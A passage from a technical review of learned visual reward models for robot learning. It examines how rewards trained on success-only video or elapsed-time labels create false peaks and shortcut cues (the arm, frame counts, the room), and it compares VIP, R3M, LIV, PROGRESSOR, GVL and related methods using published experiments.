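Each of these curves covers only one route across the map, so a smooth curve from a success doesn't show how the reward scores places that successful robots never visit. In the two-part model, the distance falls smoothly from 0.949 at the start to 0.671 at the first corner and then to zero as the robot completes the fold. Yet the same reward gives a score of 68% for hovering over an unfolded cloth.

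Ma and colleagues explored those places in another experiment. At each step, their planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, tried them in the simulator and scored each by how close its last image was to the goal image. They then let it try more sequences. If high scores mean progress, a more thorough search should complete more tasks. VIP's average success rate rose from about 30% to 44%, but R3M and ResNet, an ordinary image-recognition network, often did worse with more search. In those cases, the planner was finding images that scored higher but weren't closer to completion.

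Anyone with a simulator can repeat this test on a new reward. Success that falls with more search is a strong warning, but success that rises is weaker evidence that the reward tracks task completion. MAE, a network trained on Ego4D to fill in missing parts of images, also improved with more search but stayed far below VIP. A reward can also pass the test because its false peak is hard to reach.

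Ma and colleagues also measured how far the arm and the objects ended up from their positions in the goal image. VIP reduced both errors. With several of the other networks, the arm on average moved further from its goal pose as the planner tried to increase the score. These networks must therefore have some false peaks away from the goal pose, so the arm axis of a map should extend well beyond the robot's starting position.

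VIP closely matches the hand-written rewards on 8 of 12 tasks, but it could do so partly by following the arm. Those hand-written rewards combine the object's error with the arm's error and add a bonus for approaching the object. Plotting VIP's score against the object's error alone, with the arm fixed, would separate the object's effect on the score from the arm's.

The closest published example to the two-part model comes from Biza and colleagues. They took a network pretrained on EPIC-KITCHENS and fine-tuned it with VIP's objective on videos of each task. The fine-tuned network gave a high score to an image in which the arm matched the goal pose but had not picked up the cube. When training also included the robot's own failures, the same image received a low score.

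With VIP's objective alone, Biza and colleagues' robot learned only one of four simulated tasks, picking up a cube in the RoboMimic simulator. It failed to pick up a cube in another simulator, where the cube looked smaller. They suspect that the reward tracked the robot's movements instead of the smaller cube. In the two-part model, this corresponds to a smaller c, which makes hovering worth even more.

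### False peaks and missed rewards

A learned reward can also be low when the robot has completed the task. A false positive usually does more harm than a missed success because the robot repeats whatever earned the reward, and each repetition strengthens the habit. After a missed success, the robot can still learn from other successes that do earn a reward.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested how reward errors affect learning on a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. In one set of runs, they randomly changed a proportion of the "not there" rewards to "there", creating false positives. In another, they did the reverse. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

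Part of this difference arises because success is rare, so the same error rate adds more false rewards than it removes real ones. Suppose an untrained arm is at the target in 20 of 1,000 steps. Flipping 10% of the successes removes 2 rewards, but flipping 10% of the failures adds 98 false ones, nearly five times the number of real ones. This imbalance is realistic, since a robot learning a new task also fails most of the time.

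Random flips are also easier to average out than the mistakes of a learned reward, which gives the same wrong score whenever it sees the same image. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent correct rewards for reaching subgoals in several games, then either removed some of those rewards or added small false ones at fixed locations. The agent could collect each false reward only once, but the false rewards still did more damage than the missing ones. This comparison has the same imbalance, because the false rewards covered a percentage of the whole map, while the removals affected the same percentage of only the rewarding locations.

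The researchers also tested rewards that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction, using CLIP or a related video network fine-tuned on expert play. They reversed some recordings, negated some instructions, and joined two tasks so that the order was wrong or half was missing. The recordings no longer matched their instructions, but the scores stayed high. A map of rewards in the game Montezuma's Revenge showed that the agent collected them across much of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

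Agents did better without the learned rewards. On the game Minigrid, an agent with no added reward scored 24.9, compared with 12.4 and 19.4 for agents with the two learned rewards. The order was the same in the other two games.

Huang and colleagues then replaced one of the continuous rewards with a single reward for each instruction, given only if the score passed a high threshold. This removes some deserved credit along with the false credit, but the Minigrid score still rose from 12.4 to 31.2. The Montezuma's Revenge score hardly changed, probably because the agent now found too few rewards to guide it. The researchers acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that credit for a partly correct attempt can help a robot explore.

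Similar results appear when a success detector only decides when a robot moves on to its next instruction. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) corrupted such a detector in 10, 30 or 50% of cases. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, missed successes hurt performance moderately and false positives hurt it drastically, probably because the robot abandoned unfinished steps. But each check had an independent chance of error, so the detector usually caught a missed success soon afterwards, whereas a real detector may keep missing it for much longer.

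Missed rewards can therefore be just as serious if they affect every way the robot is likely to succeed. In the two-part model, folding the cloth and then withdrawing the arm earns only 5%. A robot that always withdraws its arm would have almost nothing to learn from, however many times it folded the cloth.

### When the wrong slope still leads to the goal

A reward that mostly follows the arm can still teach the task if the arm can't reach its goal pose without completing the task. To close a drawer, the robot has to push its gripper through the space that the open drawer occupies. The cell for "arm at the goal pose, drawer open" is therefore blank, and there is no false peak there. When the task is folding a cloth, a false peak is possible because the gripper can hover at its goal pose over an unfolded cloth.

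The route also matters. In the two-part model, the score rises throughout the correct route, through the first corner and across to the second. A robot that starts with a few good demonstrations may therefore follow the rising score to a folded cloth, while one that starts from random movements is more likely to find the direct route to hovering. More practice may also help, which is how Verghese and Atkeson explain VIP's better results in simulation. On the simulated microwave task, they found that VIP's average reward over 50 successful demonstrations was biased in certain states, and they attribute the slower learning on that task to this bias.

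Biza and colleagues' robot learned to lift a cube with VIP's objective, but this case is less convincing because the robot also received a reward for true success, which was generally enough on its own to learn the task.

Ma and colleagues used VIP to train a real robot that folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts. The robot learned by copying 20 successful demonstrations, with more weight on the steps that VIP scored highly. Without the weights, it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. It never practised for reward, so it had no chance to learn that hovering also scores well. The same kind of reward can therefore pick out the useful moments in successful recordings but still fail when a robot is free to search for the highest score.

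## Training on elapsed time and successful videos

A robot searching for reward can end up hovering instead of completing the task because nothing in the reward's training ruled hovering out. Three frames of a person opening a microwave show how this happens. Let h be 1 when the hand is at the handle and c be 1 when the door is open. The progress labels increase with elapsed time.

| Frame | h | c | Label |
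|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand at the handle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two cues, ah + bc. Fitting the middle frame requires a = 0.5, and fitting the last frame then requires b = 0.5. This reward fits every label exactly, so more training on this clip can't improve it. But a robot that reaches the handle, fails to grip it and stays there keeps a score of 0.5. That score was fair before the miss, but it can't fall afterward because h and c don't change.

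Training that samples only a few frames per video can miss the middle frame, and the remaining labels then require only that a + b = 1. A reward with a = 0 and b = 1 follows the door, while one with a = 1 and b = 0 follows the hand and gives full marks for an empty grasp. Both fit the remaining labels perfectly, so the data are no longer enough to identify which cue matters.

How much the model relies on each cue then depends on something else, such as which cue is more conspicuous. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. If both weights start at zero and the cues are equally large, the weights end at 0.5 each. If the hand changes the input three times as much as the door does, the hand contributes 0.9 of the final score and the door 0.1. Real networks are far more complicated, but an arm often fills more of the picture than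 the gap beside a door.

With squared error, the best prediction for an image is the average label of the training frames that look like it. The score for a hand at the door handle therefore depends on how long people take to get there. If reaching takes 8 seconds of a 10-second clip, the score rises to 0.8, although the door is no closer to being open. If no training frame looks like an arm in its finishing pose in front of a shut door, the labels don't constrain that image's score.

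### Networks that did better with random noise

A network that sees all the frames so far can count them, which is an even easier cue than the hand. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) tested whether progress predictors of the time did much more than count frames. They trained three published methods and two simpler networks to predict i/l, where i is the frame number and l is the length of the video, which the networks weren't given.

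The experiments used three datasets. UCF101-24 has clips of 24 activities, such as cliff diving and walking a dog. Breakfast shows 52 people preparing food in 18 kitchens, and Cholec80 has 80 recordings of gallbladder surgery.

Their main baseline never looks at a picture. For frame i of a new video, it predicts the average progress at frame i in the training videos that last that long:

p̂_i = mean of i/l_m over training videos m with l_m ≥ i

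If two training videos have 100 and 200 frames, frame 50 is 50% of the way through the first and 25% of the way through the second, so it gets the average, 37.5%. Only the longer video reaches frame 150, so that frame gets 75%.

de Boer and colleagues then replaced every frame with random noise and trained the networks again. A network with memory can still count noisy frames, while one without memory can only guess 50% each time. On UCF101-24 and Breakfast, noise worked as well as the real frames or better, with one exception. ProgressNet did better with the real frames of UCF101-24, but it still didn't beat the frame-counting baseline. The networks had fitted details of the training videos that didn't help on new ones.

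Real images did help on the surgery videos, where two networks slightly outperformed frame counting. In two example videos, the predictions shifted when the first instrument appeared and again when a collection bag appeared near the end.

To find out whether the networks or the videos were at fault, de Boer and colleagues generated 1,000 tiny videos of a progress bar filling at an uneven speed. The videos ran from 19 to 145 frames, so counting frames worked badly, with an average error of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 25 for always answering 50%. All five methods, some with a smaller image network, now beat frame counting, so they could use the image when it clearly showed progress.

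This is good evidence that those three datasets were poor tests of visual progress prediction. Anyone who trains a reward on time labels can also use the frame-counting baseline and the noise test as easy checks. The results are much weaker evidence about today's rewards. The networks tested were small and had no goal image or instruction, and none were video transformers, which many newer rewards use. VIP can't count frames, because it scores one image at a time.

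Beating the baseline wouldn't show that a reward follows completion either, because the collection bag is a sign that the surgery is nearly over, whether or not it went well. In the progress-bar videos, the visible cue is the task state, so a model has no shortcut to learn.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) marks the position of only the first frame, because a network that receives every frame's position can "cheat" by reading progress from it. It also adds partly reversed videos to the training data, because a model trained only on successes may score failures highly.

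### Good test results with the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a related problem in rewards learned from pairs of attempts, with each pair labeled to show which attempt was better. In causal confusion, the learned reward uses a feature that accompanies good performance without producing it.

The rewards took numbers, such as joint angles and distances, as input instead of images. The largest training sets contained 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts, drawn from 324 attempts by a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. Each learned reward then trained a new policy.

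| Simulated task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the problem was the learned reward.

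The feeding robot is an example of a relevant measurement becoming a shortcut. Most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth fell as the attempt improved. The distance is 0 at the mouth and negative behind it, so a reward that increases as the distance falls is higher at −10 cm than at 0. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

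The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In its training data, faster joints were slightly associated with better attempts, and spinning pushed joint speed far beyond anything in those data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds and angles, success improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because the distance to the mouth was relevant and had to stay.

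They also hid information that the true reward used. In one comparison on the feeding task, a policy trained with a learned reward that received all the information succeeded 97.3% of the time. Success fell to 4.0% when the learned reward lacked information about where the food went, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without access to the hidden information, so the learned reward needed that information but the policy did not.

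Rewards learned from video rely on camera images, which contain many irrelevant features and often don't show a decisive fact, such as whether the gripper is holding the handle. High accuracy on new recordings similar to the training videos is also weak evidence that such a reward will work for training a policy, because that training can produce images unlike any of the recordings.

The percentages don't apply to success-only video, and neither does the simple remedy. Deleting joint speed from a list of inputs is easy, but masking an arm in an image still leaves its outline. Tien and colleagues also had labels that came from the true reward and covered many bad attempts, whereas success-only video provides only elapsed time. Even so, the bad attempts didn't prevent the shortcuts, since random flailing looks little like a spinning arm or a spoon behind the head.

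### Pauses, interruptions and retries

The labels in the three-frame example were in a sensible order, but in real video they can be wrong even for the clip they describe. Suppose someone reaches the microwave after 5 seconds, stops for 10 seconds with a hand on the handle to answer a question, then takes 5 more seconds to open the door. During the pause, the label rises from 0.25 to 0.75 while the picture hardly changes. If the person spends those 10 seconds rinsing a pan instead, the label rises just as much, so the training data links images of the sink with progress toward opening the microwave.

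Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out what this does to a reward based on changes in progress. Over any stretch of H frames, a time label rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T

A label based on elapsed time is the same whether the robot smooths a cloth, waits or crumples it again. Similar states also get different labels in fast and slow recordings, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a network may fit those differences using texture, appearance or speed.

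Their correction finds similar frames in other recordings, takes at most one from each, and averages their time labels. In 150 recordings of robots flattening and folding clothes, the corrected label fell noticeably over about the next 1.7 seconds for 13.4% of frames. This is an estimate, since nobody had measured the true progress.

A robot trained with the corrected labels folded the garment in 142 of 180 attempts, compared with 131 for one trained without progress labels. The comparison doesn't show that corrected labels work better than plain time labels, because no robot was trained with the plain ones. The correction also depends on appearance, so it can't distinguish a missed grasp from one that is about to start.

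In shirt folding, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that a fully flattened shirt could receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. They asked people to mark where each subtask starts and ends, and gave each subtask its average share of the total time:

y = P + ατ

Here P is the share of the finished subtasks, α is the share of the current one, and τ runs from 0 to 1 within it. If reaching takes 40% of the time on average and opening takes 60%, a frame with the hand at the handle is always labeled 0.4, however long the reach took, and the middle of the pull is labeled 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Within a subtask the label still rises with elapsed time, so a pause halfway through the pull counts as progress. A robot that misses the handle can also still keep 0.4.

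SARM correctly classified all 12 failed robot attempts in one test, compared with 7 for ReWiND and 6 for LIV, although all three had trained on the same recordings. SARM also trained on partly reversed videos, and without them it classified 9 correctly. The subtask labels probably helped, but the size of their effect is uncertain with only 12 attempts.

When a demonstration includes a retry, a label based on elapsed time keeps rising even as something goes wrong. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, marked the moments in robot demonstrations when the operator began to correct a mistake. The reward should fall between the time before the mistake and the marked moment, then rise after the correction. A reward that returns elapsed time shows the fall in 0% of cases and the rise in 100%, because it only increases.

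Robometer came close to that pattern, scoring 8.6% and 82.8% with a frame-order correlation of 0.994 on clean successes. Qin and colleagues trained their own model without time labels near retries and used the marks to teach it the fall and recovery. Their model scored 74.0% and 96.7%, with a correlation of 0.987. Because it had trained on 30 marked recordings of each test task, the comparison favours it over the general-purpose Robometer.

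### Where the clip starts and ends

Changing where a clip starts or ends changes the labels, even without a pause. For example, in a 10-second clip, the hand might reach the handle at 5 seconds and the door might be open at 10.

| Clip | Label, hand at the handle | Label, door first open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut correctly | 0.5 | 1 |
| Starts 10 seconds early | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ends 10 seconds late | 0.25 | 0.5 |

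When progress is labeled by elapsed time, starting a clip early gives the hand more credit because walking across the kitchen counts as half the task. If the clip ends late, half the credit goes to whatever happens after the task, such as the person letting go and turning away. A reward trained on many such clips may score an open door highest when nobody is near it.

*Event2Reward* (2026) starts its labels at the first usable frame, ends them at completion and discards later frames. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label each frame with the number of seconds left until completion, and label every frame after that point 0. Starting a recording early doesn't change the labels of later frames, so a frame with the hand at the door handle is still labeled 5 seconds if the door opens 5 seconds later. Marking completion 10 seconds late would raise that label to 15. To find the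 end, they use subtask boundaries where a dataset has them and trim a fixed amount from some other recordings, so errors will remain. A pause before completion still adds seconds to the labels of the frames before the pause.

About a fifth of the 1.67 million original recordings used to train RynnValue come from EgoDex, a collection of first-person human video, and most of the rest show real or simulated robots.

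### Shuffling the frames

Several methods keep time as the label but make it harder for a network to predict time without using the images. GVL does this by shuffling every frame except the first. Ma and colleagues suggest that vision-language models have been trained on so much ordered video that frame order has become a cue. The first frame stays in place to show which way the video runs, since a video of a door opening looks like a door closing when played backwards.

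The model still needs to process the frames together. When it scored frames from a set of robot videos one at a time, the correlation between its scores and the frame order fell from 0.74 to −0.08.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of shuffling on six simulated two-armed tasks, using 1,000 attempts per task by a policy that succeeded about half the time. Without shuffling, successes and failures had largely the same distribution of frame-order correlations. With shuffling, the correlations for failures spread out almost evenly, clearly unlike those for successes. Calling an attempt a success when its correlation exceeded 0.5 was right 71% of the time, or 75% when the model had one worked example.

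Shuffling the frames only prevents the model from using their position as a shortcut. GVL's success test works because many failures contain repeated or nearly identical frames, which the model can't put back in order. If a gripper stops beside the handle, the correlation should drop. If it moves closer in every frame but never touches the door, the model could still sort the frames perfectly by distance, and the test would count the attempt as a success.

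A poor camera view causes the opposite error. An overhead camera showed too little detail to follow progress in opening a drawer, and the average correlation was 0.09. A real robot trained on examples weighted by GVL's scores opened the drawer in 4 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 without the weighting.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable to GVL. *ViVa* (2026) reports low or negative correlations for GVL and TOPReward on three robot tasks, and attributes them to the methods' lack of training and the small number of frames they receive. In Chen and colleagues' test, GVL correctly classified 5 of the 12 failures and none of the 12 successes.

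*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses shuffling during training, fine-tuning a vision-language model to rank the frames of shuffled clips, again with an anchor frame. During practice, the robot's reward is the rank correlation between the predicted progress and the true time order over a recent window. Since this correlation ignores how much the predicted progress rises, a robot could collect full reward for approaching the handle very slowly.

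### Sampling clips and frames at random

Random sampling also makes frame position less useful for predicting progress. If a clip can start anywhere and the gaps between frames vary, the fifth frame no longer corresponds to a particular amount of progress. When de Boer and colleagues trained networks on random segments at varying speeds, the networks did no better on UCF101-24 than always answering 50%, so removing the frame count as a cue did not make them use the images well.

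The same idea works much better with far more data and a large pretrained model. RynnValue receives eight frames from each clip, taken at irregular times. Half of its training sequences are fully shuffled, and the other half mostly run forwards with occasional steps back. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 976 robot attempts of differing quality. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share ranked correctly.

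| Training | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 | 85% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 | 60% |
| No shuffling | 0.159 | 58% |

This is the strongest evidence here that counting is a problem in current rewards, because the test ranks attempts by quality rather than frames by time. Removing either safeguard left the model only a little better than guessing. But each row is a single average over six datasets, and the test doesn't separate near-misses from other failures.

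Random sampling does not break the link between hand and door, since the hand still arrives before every door opens. It can also cause errors when labels measure progress through the cropped clip. If the crop ends as the hand reaches the handle, that frame gets a label of 1. This is correct if the last frame is the goal image, as in VIP, but wrong if the goal is the instruction "open the microwave", because the door is still closed. RynnValue avoids this error by always measuring the time to the point where the task is completed in the original video.

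*TimeRewarder* labels each pair of frames with the signed time between them, (v − u)/(T − 1), so a pair in reverse order has a negative label. In the three-frame example, a hand leaving the handle would have a label of −0.5. The negative label removes the credit for reaching the handle when the robot misses and withdraws, but a robot that misses and stays there keeps the credit.

### Predicting how uncertain the progress is

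Another response to bad time labels is to let the network express doubt. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a reward on about 1.29 million frames of EPIC-KITCHENS. They draw three frames at random from a video, up to 2,000 frames apart, and use the outer two as the start i and the goal g. The label for the middle frame j is

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

The network predicts a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ instead of a single number, to allow for camera motion and repeated actions. The reward is

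r = μ − 0.4H

where H is the entropy of the curve, which grows with its spread. Doubling σ costs the robot about 0.28.

The flattened shirt shows what this does. Suppose frames that look alike have labels of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, each with a target spread of 0.05. The best-fitting curve has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of

√(0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.30

The reward is lower by 0.4 × ln(0.30/0.05), or about 0.72, than for a state whose label is always 0.5. The penalty therefore reduces credit for images that appear at varying times, such as those during a pause. It also reduces credit for flattening a shirt, which is real progress.

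The uncertainty penalty may not apply when the hand is at the handle. If people usually reach the handle about halfway through the clip, the network can predict progress of 0.5 with low uncertainty, and a robot that misses the handle still receives the full 0.5. The penalty prevents some errors caused by inconsistent timing, but not errors caused by a cue that was consistent in every successful video.

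PROGRESSOR has two other safeguards. When training on human video, it sometimes replaces the middle frame with one from another video and labels it −1. This should help it reject unrelated scenes, but probably not a frame of the right kitchen with the door still shut. During reinforcement learning, a step called push-back retrains the network to score the robot's attempts at 0.9 times its current prediction, while expert videos keep their usual labels.

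Push-back can reduce the reward for hovering, because images of hovering are much more common in the robot's attempts than in the expert videos. In simulation, it helped most with opening a door and hammering. But it also lowers the scores of successful attempts. On a simple reaching task, the robot learned quickly and then got worse, probably because push-back penalised behaviour that was already good.

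Ayalew and colleagues also tested the human-video reward on a real robot, without push-back. For each of four tasks, they recorded 20 successes and 20 failures, then trained a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to moments with high reward. On average, the policies weighted by PROGRESSOR succeeded more often than those weighted by GVL, VIP or R3M, even though VIP and R3M were trained on the same human video.

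Their published score curves compare successful and failed attempts to push a block to a cup. The failed attempts stop halfway, leaving both the arm and the block far from their positions in the goal image, so either could explain the lower score. Their recordings of failed drawer attempts, in which the robot misses the handle by a few centimetres, would be a harder test of whether the reward depends on the drawer's position.

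## Choosing image features, contrast examples and goals

PROGRESSOR learns from a number attached to each frame. VIP, LIV and R3M learn mainly by comparing frames, so the cue they follow depends on which frames the builder compares.

The usual method is contrastive learning. It takes an image x, a match x⁺ that should end up close to it, and some negatives x⁻ that should end up further away. The loss is

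L = −log [ e^{s(x, x⁺)} / ( e^{s(x, x⁺)} + Σ e^{s(x, x⁻)} ) ]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over the negatives. The loss is close to zero when the match is much more similar to x than any negative is.

### Negatives from other videos

Suppose the match comes from the same clip as x, and 100 negatives come from clips of other kitchens. A network that encodes only the kitchen could give a similarity of 0 to frames from the same kitchen and −10 to all others. The loss is then log(1 + 100e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.005, so training can barely reduce it further, even though the network ignores the door.

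Adding one negative from the same clip raises the loss to about log 2, or 0.69, because the kitchen-only network gives the negative a similarity of 0, the same as the match. To lower the loss, the network has to encode something that changes during the clip.

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. Each recorded game had its own maze. When negatives came only from other games, the network soon identified the match almost 100% of the time, but the distances between its embeddings poorly matched the number of moves between positions. It had mostly grouped the positions by maze. Taking two pairs from each game, so that some negatives came from the same maze, made the distances match the number of moves more closely and increased the share of puzzles solved.

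That result is controlled, since only the sampling changed. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, the same change raised the correlation between embedding distance and time from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9. But this correlation is another measure of frame order, so it doesn't show that the distances track task completion.

Taking negatives from the same video stops the model from using the room as a shortcut, but it can still use the hand and the camera, which also change during a clip. The claim about the hand and camera is an inference for kitchen video, because the puzzles contain no hands.

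The choice of which images to match also matters. *Watching the World Go By* (2020) treats any two frames of a video as a match, because a video's content rarely changes suddenly. This helps a network recognise objects, but in a reward it would give the shut door and the open door similar features. *TCLR* (2021) points out that matching clips from one video teaches a network to ignore changes within that video. To prevent this, the paper adds clips from other parts of the same video as negatives.

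### Four objectives for rewards

| Objective | Frames it draws together | Frames it separates | Cues that can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, two cameras | The same moment from two viewpoints | Other moments in the same video | Anything that changes, including the hand |
| R3M | Two frames close in time | A later frame, and a frame from another video | The room, plus anything that changes |
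| VIP | The first and last frames of a stretch | The frames between, indirectly | Anything that changes steadily towards the end |
| LIV | As VIP, plus a last frame and its caption | As VIP, plus last frames of other clips | As VIP, plus the objects in the caption |

The last column is mostly inferred from the objectives. The best evidence for the hand comes from *Time-Contrastive Networks* (TCN; Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017), which used two phones at once to film people pouring liquids. Encoding the room or the viewpoint can't reduce TCN's loss much, because the negatives show the same room and the matches show different viewpoints.

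They then took frames from new videos, found the most similar frame in another video and checked whether the two matched on several facts. The frames differed on whether the hand was touching the container 7.8% of the time, and on whether the receiving cup held liquid 31.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% for both. So even with carefully chosen negatives, the embedding captured the hand much better than the task state. Liquid in a clear cup is hard to see, which may explain part of the gap.

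A real robot learned to pour beads in 10 rounds of 10 attempts, using a reward from a time-contrastive network (TCN). For that experiment, Sermanet and colleagues also trained the network on video of robot arms and of people handling cups without pouring.

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) adds a language score to the comparisons in the table. Nair and colleagues trained a second network to compute this score from the first image, the current image and the instruction. The score should rise during the video and be higher for the video that matches the instruction than for another one. They built the network to shape the image features, but others have used its score as a reward.

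Ma and colleagues compared LIV with R3M in a simulated kitchen, using both correct and random instructions. Planning with R3M's score completed 8.8% of the tasks with the correct instruction and 12.1% with a random one. They concluded that R3M rewarded almost any visible change, because later frames usually look more different from the first. Planning also started with the gripper near the right object, so a change there was fairly likely to be the right one. After they fine-tuned R3M on recordings from the same kitchen, planning with it completed 16.1% of the tasks with correct instructions and none with random ones.

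### The same data with different losses

The released versions of R3M, VIP and LIV differ in their training data and networks, so comparing them can't show which objective is best. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) varied only the objective in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a general vision-language model, SigLIP2, separately with each objective on 132 successful demonstrations by a simulated robot, three for each of 44 tasks. They then tested the resulting models on three tasks left out of training.

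Their simplest loss, a triplet loss, compares an earlier frame and a later frame of one video with the instruction:

L = max(0, s(earlier, text) − s(later, text) + α)

The loss is zero once the later frame beats the earlier one by the margin α.

One test took 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and mediocre attempts and counted how often a model gave the higher score to the moment with the higher simulator reward. The other measured frame-order correlation on 50 expert attempts per task. The table's first column averages all tasks and views, and the correlations use three cameras together.

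| Loss | Pairs in the right order | Press button | Open drawer | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| TCN with text | 65.9% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| VIP with text | 58.1% | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| VIP with text and images | 56.1% | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.43 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| No fine-tuning | 46.9% | −0.56 | −0.29 | 0.12 |

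Roy and colleagues conclude that differences in data and networks may account for much of the apparent progress in recent methods. Their experiment supports this for small sets of robot demonstrations scored against an instruction, but it is a less fair test of VIP, which was designed for goal images. In an earlier small test with image goals, Ma and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with VIP ahead of TCN. VIP's distances fell smoothly, while TCN's had many false low points.

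The "LIV" row also uses a slightly different objective from the original LIV. Ma and colleagues had proved that VIP's objective with text becomes CLIP's objective if each video is its last frame repeated, so they kept CLIP's objective and dropped VIP's objective with text. Roy and colleagues included both, and had to lower the learning rate because training was unstable.

The source of the negatives can't explain the ranking, because the triplet loss and the VIP losses all use negatives from within each video, yet they ranked far apart.

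Every loss failed to order the frames of door opening. Roy and colleagues blame the task's two stages, since the robot has to reach the door and then move it. But opening a drawer has the same two stages, and the triplet loss reached 0.90 on that task. They note that pressing a button depends mainly on how close the gripper gets. A reward that followed only the gripper could therefore do well on it. None of the tests varied the gripper and the object separately.

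### Small objects and slow features

The network's design can also favour large cues. R3M and VIP use ResNet-50, which turns a standard 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells and averages their features into one embedding. If the arm changes ten cells and the gap beside the door changes one, by the same amount per cell, the arm can shift the average ten times as far. Training can offset this by producing stronger features for the gap, but success-only video provides little signal for this. This explanation is an inference from the design. TCN's network doesn't average features in this way, but it still captured the hand better than the liquid.

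*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) built a reward from CLIP and trained it on robot video with instructions. One version compressed the whole video into a single embedding before comparing it with the instruction. Another passed the frame embeddings and the instruction through a network together, so the instruction could affect which details the network used. In 19 test scenes, where a robot grasped different objects from the same starting point, the first version chose the correct attempt 60% of the time and the second 80%. Each frame was still a single embedding, so the gain came from combining the frames and the text earlier.

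Features that stay constant can also cause problems for networks that learn by predicting the next frame's embedding from the current one, because anything that never moves is easy to predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) demonstrated this with a million short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The embeddings recorded the dot's position well when the noise changed in every frame, but failed to record it when the noise stayed fixed within each video. This happened under both of the losses tested, one of which was contrastive. Encoding the fixed noise is enough to solve the task, because the noise is identical in every frame of a video and differs between videos. Adding a single dot that stayed still also hurt performance.

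In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that such networks select features in sets. For example, a traffic light may change unpredictably, but its colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, so a network that encodes the cyclist benefits from encoding the light too. In their experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to recover from the embedding as it became more useful for predicting other features.

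They also found that adding a training target for one feature can strengthen the encoding of a second feature if the first helps predict the second's future values. Their theory predicts the same effect for features that help predict the target. If that holds, training a network to predict the door's position could strengthen its encoding of the hand, since the hand usually moves the door. This is a reason to repeat the arm test after adding such a target. The experiments used simple image sequences and embeddings too small to encode every feature, so applying the results to kitchens is an inference.

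VIP should be less prone to learning constant features, because its distance to the goal has to shrink from frame to frame and constant features can't make it shrink. Its objective favours slow, steady change, which can come from a door swinging open but also from a camera moving closer.

### Objects, verbs and the order of moments

Training that contrasts captions mostly with clips of other chores, as LIV's does, also teaches a network little about verbs. "Open the microwave" and "close the microwave" name the same object, so a network that only detects microwaves can match both captions to microwave clips without learning the difference. Alakuijala and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing how to evaluate their reward. A model could match many captions to videos from the objects alone, without using order or success, so they built the 19 scenes with the same objects in every attempt.

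Their training adds a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful video:

max(0, S(v₁…v_t) − S(v₁…v_{t+1}))

Here S is the score for all frames up to the given moment. Adding this term raised accuracy on the 19 scenes from 80.0% to as much as 88.4%. All four strengths tested improved accuracy, but the largest gain amounts to fewer than two scenes, and the strength was chosen using those same scenes.

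The penalty favours scores that follow the order of moments, whatever the reason. A score that counts frames or never changes avoids the penalty completely because it never falls. The scenes also test whether the model recognises the right object, but not whether it interprets the verb correctly.

The reward as a whole helped robots learn. On six simulated tasks not used to train it, adding it to a reward for true success gave an average success rate of 72%, compared with 41% for the success reward alone. Adding R3M's score, fine-tuned on the same recordings, gave 16%. Adding a poorly matched learned reward can therefore lead to worse results than using a correct reward alone.

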